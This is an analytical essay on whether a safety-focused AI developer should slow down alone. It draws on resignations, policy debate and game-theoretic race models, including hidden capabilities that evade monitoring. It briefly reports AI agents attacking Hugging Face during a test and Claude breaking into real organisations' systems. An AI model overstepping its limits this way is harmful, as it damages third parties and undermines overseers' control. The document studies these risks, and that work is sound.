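Anthropic published its main argument against pausing alone on 4 June 2026, in the essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. A pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. A joint pause would need verification and agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

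Several of the replies accepted this. Felstead (2026) agreed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that one company's pause would accomplish little, even though antitrust law would not prevent it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Who Can Say No?* that a lone pauser could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

People who want careful developers to stay at the frontier usually mention access to the best models for safety research, money to pay for that research, the ability to recruit, a hearing with governments, and influence over the industry's standards. A developer that loses first place can keep most of these by staying near the front, which is easier than staying first.

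Anthropic's own aim seems to have shifted from staying near the frontier to pushing it forward. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team there until about August 2026, recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think that pushing it forward was desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that risked falling behind.

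### Safety research on the best models

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, has proposed a plan that depends on a lead. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their worried employees should quit. He would most like a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies at the front to pause together just before superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead lasts, while they use their nearly superhuman models for alignment research. A careful company in second place could take part only if the leader was careful too.

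The lead may be too short for this. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use up, which is at the low end of what the available tests suggest. The companies might also fail to agree, and Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander accepts that risk.

Other safety research needs strong models but not the strongest. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do by itself and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of computing, which many universities could afford. But the result did not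 carry over cleanly to full-size production models, and only a company that has such models, or someone it gives access to, can test whether a result does.

Companies give some outsiders access. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving to METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside this autumn. An evaluator like METR doesn't need its own frontier model, but it depends on a company that has one and can decide what the evaluator may publish.

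### Money and computing power

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that a company can afford expensive precautions, such as more monitoring or a delay when something looks risky, only if it has a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. A company on the edge of bankruptcy won't delay a product for safety's sake, but a company can sell its models successfully without being in first place, as at least two of the three leading American companies do.

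A company that paused AI development would still have money coming in at first. *When AI builds itself* appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blog post, called it "pretty convenient" to propose a pause during which the company's billions in revenue would continue. The revenue would continue during a pause of a few months, but over a year or two customers would move to whoever had the better model.

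According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, The Information estimated that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet these commitments. If it slowed down, it would also lose the ability to pay for chips it ordered to speed up its work. That is a real problem for the company, but a poor reason for anyone else to want it to keep competing.

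### Recruiting, and the people who left

A reputation for caution has helped Anthropic hire. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI might be sending researchers to Anthropic. A critic, Samin, describes something similar as a kind of bait, saying that OpenAI once attracted talented people with its non-profit structure and Anthropic now attracts them by talking about safety. Either way, people joined because they thought Anthropic was more careful, and a company can have that reputation without having the best model. But they probably also wanted to work somewhere that mattered, so a company far behind would find it harder to hire them.

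A company that races to keep its place can lose the same people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public post, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought that trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

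Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would do later, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked others to follow. In an open letter published in *Transformer* on 8 October (Bengio 2026), he told researchers that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave the frontier companies. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with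 the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each American company's claim that it alone would deploy the technology morally.

Bengio could offer an alternative. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is a lot for a research group, but only about 0.04% of the top estimate for Anthropic's computing agreements. LawZero can pursue its own approach with that money, but it can't study the newest models from the inside. Bengio wrote that it lacked time and people, and by Zarkesh's account, few people leave Anthropic.

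### A hearing with governments

Coxon posted without a company's backing, and his post drew more than 115 million views in about a day. Thompson (2026) reported in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works".

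The resignation drew public attention, at least that week, although researchers had resigned with similar warnings for years without much effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing, because the Hugging Face attack and a run of startling results had already made the public uneasy. Further resignations may get less attention.

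Coxon also had support from people still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought this support from current employees set the episode apart from earlier resignations. If every worried employee had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed what Coxon said.

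Bengio also got a hearing without having a frontier model. He addressed the United Nations Security Council in September about the summer's incidents, and said that the companies admitted to catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. Altman and Amodei gave speeches that Bengio found very similar to his own. A famous scientist can evidently speak to the same audience as the chief executives, though most scientists don't have that access.

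Leading companies can tell governments things that nobody else knows. For example, only a company with unreleased models could have given December's warning about cryptography. But two companies were able to give it, so neither had to be in first place. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Access to government is valuable only if the company asks for the right things. Samin alleges that Anthropic lobbied against binding versions of its own kind of safety policy and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Unlike Bengio, a company with hundreds of billions of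 dollars in commitments has its own interests to protect when it talks to a government.

### Influence over standards

A developer can publish a standard without being in the lead. Microsoft, which is not one of the three leaders, published a draft code of conduct for its models in September, with rules against resisting shutdown and hiding reasoning from auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to emergency stops on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The sample includes only safeguards that caught on, so we can't tell from it how often a rule adopted by one party didn't spread.

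A developer probably does need to be near the front for others to copy its practices. Rivals watch companies that compete with them for customers and staff, and a precaution is more persuasive if a company has used it on a powerful model and stayed in business. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, though how far other companies follow is disputed. A developer doesn't need the very best model to have this influence, because a competitor a month or two behind would still be hard to ignore.

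A developer that slips from first to second place can no longer carry out Alexander's plan but loses little else. One that falls a year behind would lose most of its revenue growth, its ability to see the newest dangers and some of its recruits.

### Does it matter who gets there first?

Even a company with no influence over others might do some good by being in front instead of a less careful company. When a careful developer slows down alone, it shrinks the safety-minded share, which is the share of frontier development done by developers who take more care than their rivals. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

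Suppose a careful developer has a 40% chance of being the first to reach some critical capability, such as AI that can do AI research without people. If it gets there first, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe. Its rivals have the other 60%, and a 20% risk if one of them is first. The total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

If the careful developer slows down and its chance of being first drops to 10%, the total becomes

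0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%.

Slowing alone therefore adds three percentage points if nobody follows. Now suppose that a general slowdown, in which the rivals join, would halve the original risk to 8%. The careful developer's choice is then a gamble that loses three points if the others ignore it and gains eight if they follow. Let *q* be the amount by which slowing alone raises the chance of a general slowdown, which would otherwise not happen. Slowing pays if

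*q* × 8% + (1 − *q*) × 19% < 16%,

which means that *q* must be more than 3/11, or about 27 percentage points. If a general slowdown already had a 20% chance of happening anyway, the developer would need to add only about 22 points.

That is still a lot to expect from one company, but the answer depends heavily on the 20%. Only the rivals' risk changes in the next table.

| Risk if a rival is first | Total if the developer keeps pace | Total if it slows and nobody follows | Total in a general slowdown | Needed rise in the chance of a general slowdown |
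|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | Any rise at all |
| 12% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% | About 10 points |
| 15% | 13% | 14.5% | 6.5% | About 19 points |
| 20% | 16% | 19% | 8% | About 27 points |
| 30% | 22% | 28% | 11% | About 35 points |

The extra risk from slowing alone is the share the developer gives up, multiplied by the difference between its rivals' risk and its own. If the developer's own risk is 10% and it gives up 30 points of share, slowing adds 3 percentage points of risk when its rivals' risk is 20%, but only 0.6 points when their risk is 12%.

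Alexander and his opponents dispute different parts of this calculation. He thinks *q* is tiny, and complains that people would give up the fallback plan for "infinitesimal" gains in the chance of a global pause. If he is right, slowing alone fails in every row except the first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a developer would lose much less share in a sensible pause. In his version, a company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. If such a trial pause cut the developer's chance of being first from 40% to 35%, it would need to raise the chance of a general slowdown by only about six percentage points to be worthwhile.

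A developer could promise to pause if its rivals do, and so lose no share. Irving doubts that it is always easier to get a company to do this than to slow down alone. To keep such a promise, the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do.

### How much more careful is the careful developer?

Felstead noticed that every company may believe it is the careful one and so conclude that it should keep going. If two companies both put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, at least one of them is wrong. If both are really at 15%, neither makes the world safer by beating the other. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a similar objection to Alexander's plan. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that however thoughtful the plan sounds, it is in practice the same as openly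 racing for dominance, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys".

There is some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved, and none of Anthropic's incidents has been as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. But Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, thinks that is partly luck. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Coxon's comparison was mostly about attitudes, and those at Anthropic had not stopped it from racing. This evidence doesn't measure how much more careful Anthropic is, but it fits a moderate difference better than a huge one.

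How much it matters which developer leads also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, a less careful company will probably manage it too, since it doesn't want to lose control of its AI either. If it is beyond anyone's present methods, the careful company will fail along with the rest. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that if the problems are much harder than that, "things look rather grim for everyone". Extra care is worth most when alignment is difficult but achievable, so someone who is very pessimistic about alignment has less reason than a moderate to worry about who is in front.

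### What the sum leaves out

The rivals' 20% risk is fixed in the calculation, but a developer that slows down may be able to change it. It could spend the time on safety research and publish the results. If that cut the rivals' risk to a little under 17%, slowing down would break even without any rival joining in. The same drop could come from rivals rushing less once their strongest competitor had slowed down. But they might rush more if they saw a chance to take its customers.

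Staff who resign don't necessarily slow their company down. If the people who answer Bengio's call had been keeping their company's risk at 10%, and it rose to 15% without them, total risk would rise from 16% to 18% even though no developer had slowed down. Their work elsewhere would have to cut everyone's risk by about a ninth to offset this. If they had mainly been improving the company's products, their departure could slow it, and the earlier calculation would apply. A safety researcher and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon may therefore have different reasons to leave.

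The sum also leaves out the influence that a developer loses by falling behind. If a weaker Anthropic would have less success in asking for a law, that loss has to be subtracted from *q*. The loss is probably small for a delay of weeks and large for a permanent halt.

Like the more hopeful version of Gan's model, the calculation also assumes that the first developer to reach the critical capability ends the danger from the others. If that assumption is wrong and two developers both reach the capability, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 28%, whichever gets there first. A careful developer then doesn't make the world safer by winning, and the only ways to lower the risk are to make both developers safer or to stop one of them from reaching the capability.

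## When does a rival have its own reason to slow down?

Slowing alone is less risky if rivals would then find it in their own interest to slow down too. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to find out when this happens. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If racing is the only equilibrium, rivals will keep racing whatever one careful developer does. If mutual slowing is also an equilibrium, a rival that expects the others to stay slow does best by slowing too.

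### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

The first formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

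A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the top of the range of possible capabilities. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to a *μ* of 2.

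| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so each expects less harm from being careless.

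Information raises the risk of disaster when it lets every team know the ranking. A team just behind the leader can then see that taking slightly less care would put it in front, so the leader also takes less care in order to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a care level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely careful, because the runner-up can't overtake it by cutting corners.

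Adding teams lowers the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own if enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

The teams choose once, so none can slow down, see what the others do and then respond. When Armstrong and colleagues set enmity at 1, the teams fear a disaster no more than defeat. A developer that feared extinction more than defeat would have a stronger reason to slow down than those teams.

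### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 24 September 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Safety, meaning the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, advances at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below that level. If either goes above it, both face a risk at every moment of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

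The firms care only about profit. A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* from its own progress and falls at a smaller rate *β* from its rival's progress, so when both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed and that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race. If the firms instead keep exactly level with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. Racing earns them an extra 5 percentage points of growth but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level, both firms prefer pacing when

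yearly hazard > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 10% = 5%.

For example, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing with a hazard of 8% is worth only 7.7 times that profit.

But each firm controls only its own speed. If one slows while the other keeps racing, it loses ground, and the danger soon depends entirely on the firm still racing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, which counts all the profit a firm gains from its own progress, including what it takes from its rival. If a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 20%, the cutoff is 15%.

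| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Is racing by both stable? | Is pacing by both stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Over 15% | No | Yes |

Between 5% and 15%, the firms are in a stag hunt, in which each would rather pace, but only if the other does. The heads of two leading developers have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) that Demis Hassabis was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

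### What the follower does when the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it, advancing only as fast as safety does, or stopping if it is already above the safe level. Once the firms are tied, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader therefore has to give up its lead before its rival will slow down.

The leader will wait for the follower only if its lead is small. With the numbers above and a hazard of 8%, a leader at the safety level would wait for a follower up to about a year and a half of full-speed progress behind. The follower would need about three years to catch up, because the leader would still be moving at half speed. With a larger lead, the leader would race on because waiting would lose it too much profit. The gaps between the leading American companies are probably well below this limit, although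 the limit depends on profit figures that are only illustrative.

The firms also have less reason to slow down if they wait too long, because models already above the safe level stay dangerous during a pause. In the same example, two tied firms would stop if safety took less than about 2.3 years to catch up with them. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing and accept the risk.

A leader can lose by slowing down when its rival is determined to race. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work through, a leader with a small lead waits for the follower, but the follower keeps racing, so the leader starts racing again and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that cares only about profit would avoid even this small loss. Above the higher cutoff, though, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger depends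 only on the leader while it stays ahead.

Pausing alone can also guarantee a firm a minimum payoff. If it stops while tied with its rival at the safety level, only the rival can create danger, and a disaster would end the rival's profits too. The rival's self-interest therefore partly protects the firm that stopped. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate the least a firm can earn in any equilibrium, even if firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far. They start with the payoff a firm can guarantee by racing, then show that it can secure more by pausing at an earlier stage. They repeat this argument backwards in time until the minimum stops rising.

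The minimum earnings a firm can secure for itself also limit the probability of disaster by any given date, because a firm facing a higher probability would earn less than that minimum. The result requires safety to advance at more than half of full speed. It also requires firms to discount future profits at a higher rate than their own progress raises them. The example above does not meet this second condition.

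### How much danger a profit-seeking firm accepts

At a hazard of 4% a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three, yet both firms in the example would still race. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could mean an average of only a little over 1% a year. So a firm could accept a danger that most people would find intolerable and still have no selfish reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing is easier to sustain if firms also count the harm to society, and the people who run these companies would presumably count their own deaths too.

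Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because a firm then gives up less growth to keep level with safety. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But the firms in the model can't speed up safety research, so a firm that slows down gains nothing by moving staff to safety work, even though real developers give such moves as one of their main reasons for slowing. In the model, the follower also learns nothing from the leader, and both firms agree on how large the danger is. If one firm thought the hazard was 1% and the other thought it was 20%, the more worried firm could not count on its rival to slow down, even after the rival had caught up.

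### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Developers keep their strongest models in-house, so a rival can't easily tell whether a company that claims to be pacing itself really is. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding each firm's new capabilities for a fixed time. They also give the firms a threat that supports pacing. Each firm keeps its capabilities level with safety, but if it sees that the other has stopped doing so, it races from then on.

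The threat to race in response is weaker when the rival takes time to notice that a firm has secretly started racing. By then the firm has a head start, which it keeps even if the rival also races at full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed, the rival keeps to that pace, and capabilities stay hidden for six months, the head start is worth three months of full-speed progress.

Given the profit figures above, pacing can remain an equilibrium with a delay of up to about three years if the yearly hazard is 8%, one year if it is 6%, and six months if it is 5.5%. Fiercer competition shortens these times. If a firm's own progress raised its profit by 100% a year instead of 30%, and its rival's progress lowered it by 90% instead of 20%, the limit at an 8% hazard would be only about seven months. Racing is also an equilibrium, however short the delay is.

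In this version, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and developers use unreleased models to build better ones, so secret progress is more dangerous and more valuable than they assume.

One proposed remedy is for firms to commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. One difficulty is that a firm may withhold evidence that might help its rivals, as Anthropic did in METR's study of the company. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by confirming how fast a developer is progressing without publishing the developer's methods.

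The two economists' July paper suggests that openness is not always enough. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, a firm that stops loses profit to a rival that carries on, and the danger continues in the meantime. It can then be an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Shorter delays give both firms more reason to stop, but they also tempt each firm to wait until it is sure the other has stopped.

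Whether a rival stops also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and if it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. With moderate trust, the firms could stop immediately or race endlessly. In that case, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because firms that lose little by waiting for proof have less reason to stop without it. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if others verifiably did so could encourage the same kind of waiting.

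Armstrong and colleagues thought information dangerous because teams that choose only once can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a firm to hurry, but proof that the rival has kept its word encourages it to wait. Gan's model of agreements between countries adds a time limit. Monitors have to discover a secret advance early enough for the other side to respond, so the time they have to detect it is the catch-up time minus the time needed to organise a response.

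### Three developers competing for one prize

Gan (2026) also models a race within one country, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

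If one rule covered all three developers, they would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset what they lose by waiting. When they compete, they require a cut of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each developer ignores the danger to the other two, and 7.5 arise because delay reduces its chance of winning the prize. The competing developers therefore finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the best common rule.

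Gan then holds one developer to a lower share and calculates how the others respond.

| One developer's research share | Its two rivals' share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three use the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one competitor drops back, its rivals slow down a little out of self-interest. Each of them is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from going even faster. But even a developer that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

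When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. If there are only two developers, the other always slows at least slightly. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what a developer keeps without winning it. With four, it must be worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main example the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so with three developers, a very small slowdown by one does not change the others' behaviour.

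More competitors also make each developer race harder in Gan's model, much as Armstrong and colleagues found. Two racing developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. Four developers spend 95%, and the probability rises to 81%. Gan assumes that a given research share is equally dangerous however many developers there are, so these increases come only from competition.

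Safety research weakens restraint in Gan's model but supports it in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model. When Gan raises every developer's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the developers race faster because safer technology gives them less reason to hold back, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress supports pacing because firms can advance in step with it and react if a rival breaks away. Gan's developers can't react, because each chooses one research share for the entire period. The effect of safety research on restraint may therefore depend on whether developers can see and respond to each other's moves.

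If all developers published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, so each would slow to the common pace on its own. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they publish. Even so, a rival has less reason to race when it gains less from moving faster, which helps explain why it slows down.

Gan set the strength of competition, rather than measuring it, so that racing developers would spend an assumed half of their computing power on capability research. The 75% risk at full speed is also an assumption. If it were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 4%, a much smaller gain. If it were below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model would make developers race at the assumed speed.

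### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and declaring a moratorium. Racing makes a state more likely to come first, but a racing state that comes first has a 15% chance of losing control. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow loss of control to be much worse than losing to even the most hostile rival. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control is worth −*C*.

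Their formulas give cutoffs for *C*. Suppose the states are evenly matched, place no value on losing the race safely, and are moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *C* is below about 0.8, racing is the only stable outcome (Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption). Between 0.8 and 2.2, mutual racing and a mutual moratorium are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 2.2, each state does best to stop even if the other races (Safe Harmony).

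These cutoffs rise to about 1.6 and 8.9 if the uncertainty is half as large, because racing then decides the winner more reliably. They fall if coming second is less disastrous. A state that expected to share in the benefits of a rival's success would therefore stop racing even if it feared losing control less.

The leader usually has more reason to stop than the follower. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice stops regardless of its rival once *C* exceeds about 0.3. The weaker state joins it only if *C* exceeds about 1.8. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium also races when the leader slows, but it has a reason to stop once it draws level. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower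 chooses only once, so it can't race to catch up and then stop.

The model also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, although in reality they may disagree. It ends when one state builds superintelligence, although the other might go on to build its own. It leaves out domestic politics, so a government can't lose an election over its decision.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

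These models predict what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested real people in a simplified race. They recruited volunteers online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. They analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs. The game is adapted from one in *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study that Han also worked on. In that game, safe development is slower and costs more.

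In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

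Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions failed. They had registered in advance that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. In a 10% group, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64% of the time. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

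The payoffs help explain why greater risk made so little difference. At every level of risk, the game rewarded players for being slightly less careful than their opponents. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. One unsafe choice turns the tie into a win. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

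In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, participants tended to copy their opponent. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.9 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants copied safe choices too, which is good news for a developer that slows alone. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In another analysis, which allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

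The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out the participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do it again.

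Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most common strategy was always to choose unsafe development. At 60%, it was to start with unsafe development and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it was to start with safe development and then copy the opponent. If real developers followed this last strategy, one that slowed first could get its rival to slow too, but in the simulation the strategy became the most common only when the personal risk was very high.

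Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later had seven versions of language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Some could state the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how a rival company would behave.

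The human experiment also left out the shared danger that, in most of the models, gives rivals a reason to slow down. A setback hurt only the winner, so the only risk a player faced from an opponent's recklessness was losing. If one player's unsafe choices could have made both players lose everything, participants might have been more willing to slow down together, or more afraid of being the only one to slow down.

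## Can one developer's restraint change what others do?

A rival with no reason of its own to slow down may still adopt a careful developer's practices. It may do so because someone has shown that they work (a demonstration effect), because job candidates and customers prefer companies that have them, or because a government requires them. The public can also force a change. If a company gives up something very valuable and explains why, people may become alarmed enough to demand action.

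Copying and recruitment spread a developer's practices best when rivals give up little by adopting them. Governments can require practices that demand more of rivals, though they often start from something a company already does. A full pause by a leading developer might alarm the public enough to make every developer stop, but no leading developer has tried one yet.

### The race to the top

Anthropic tries to influence other developers mainly by setting practices they will copy and by competing with them for staff. Amodei calls this strategy the race to the top, by which he does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use and risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. When recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies come under pressure to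 adopt it. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure.

The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own experience, and he does not name the practices that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates mention whatever makes them look like a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false impression of what recruits want.

In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues from these admissions that a company racing for first place pushes its rivals to race too, and that it could spread its practices from second or joint first place without pushing them as hard.

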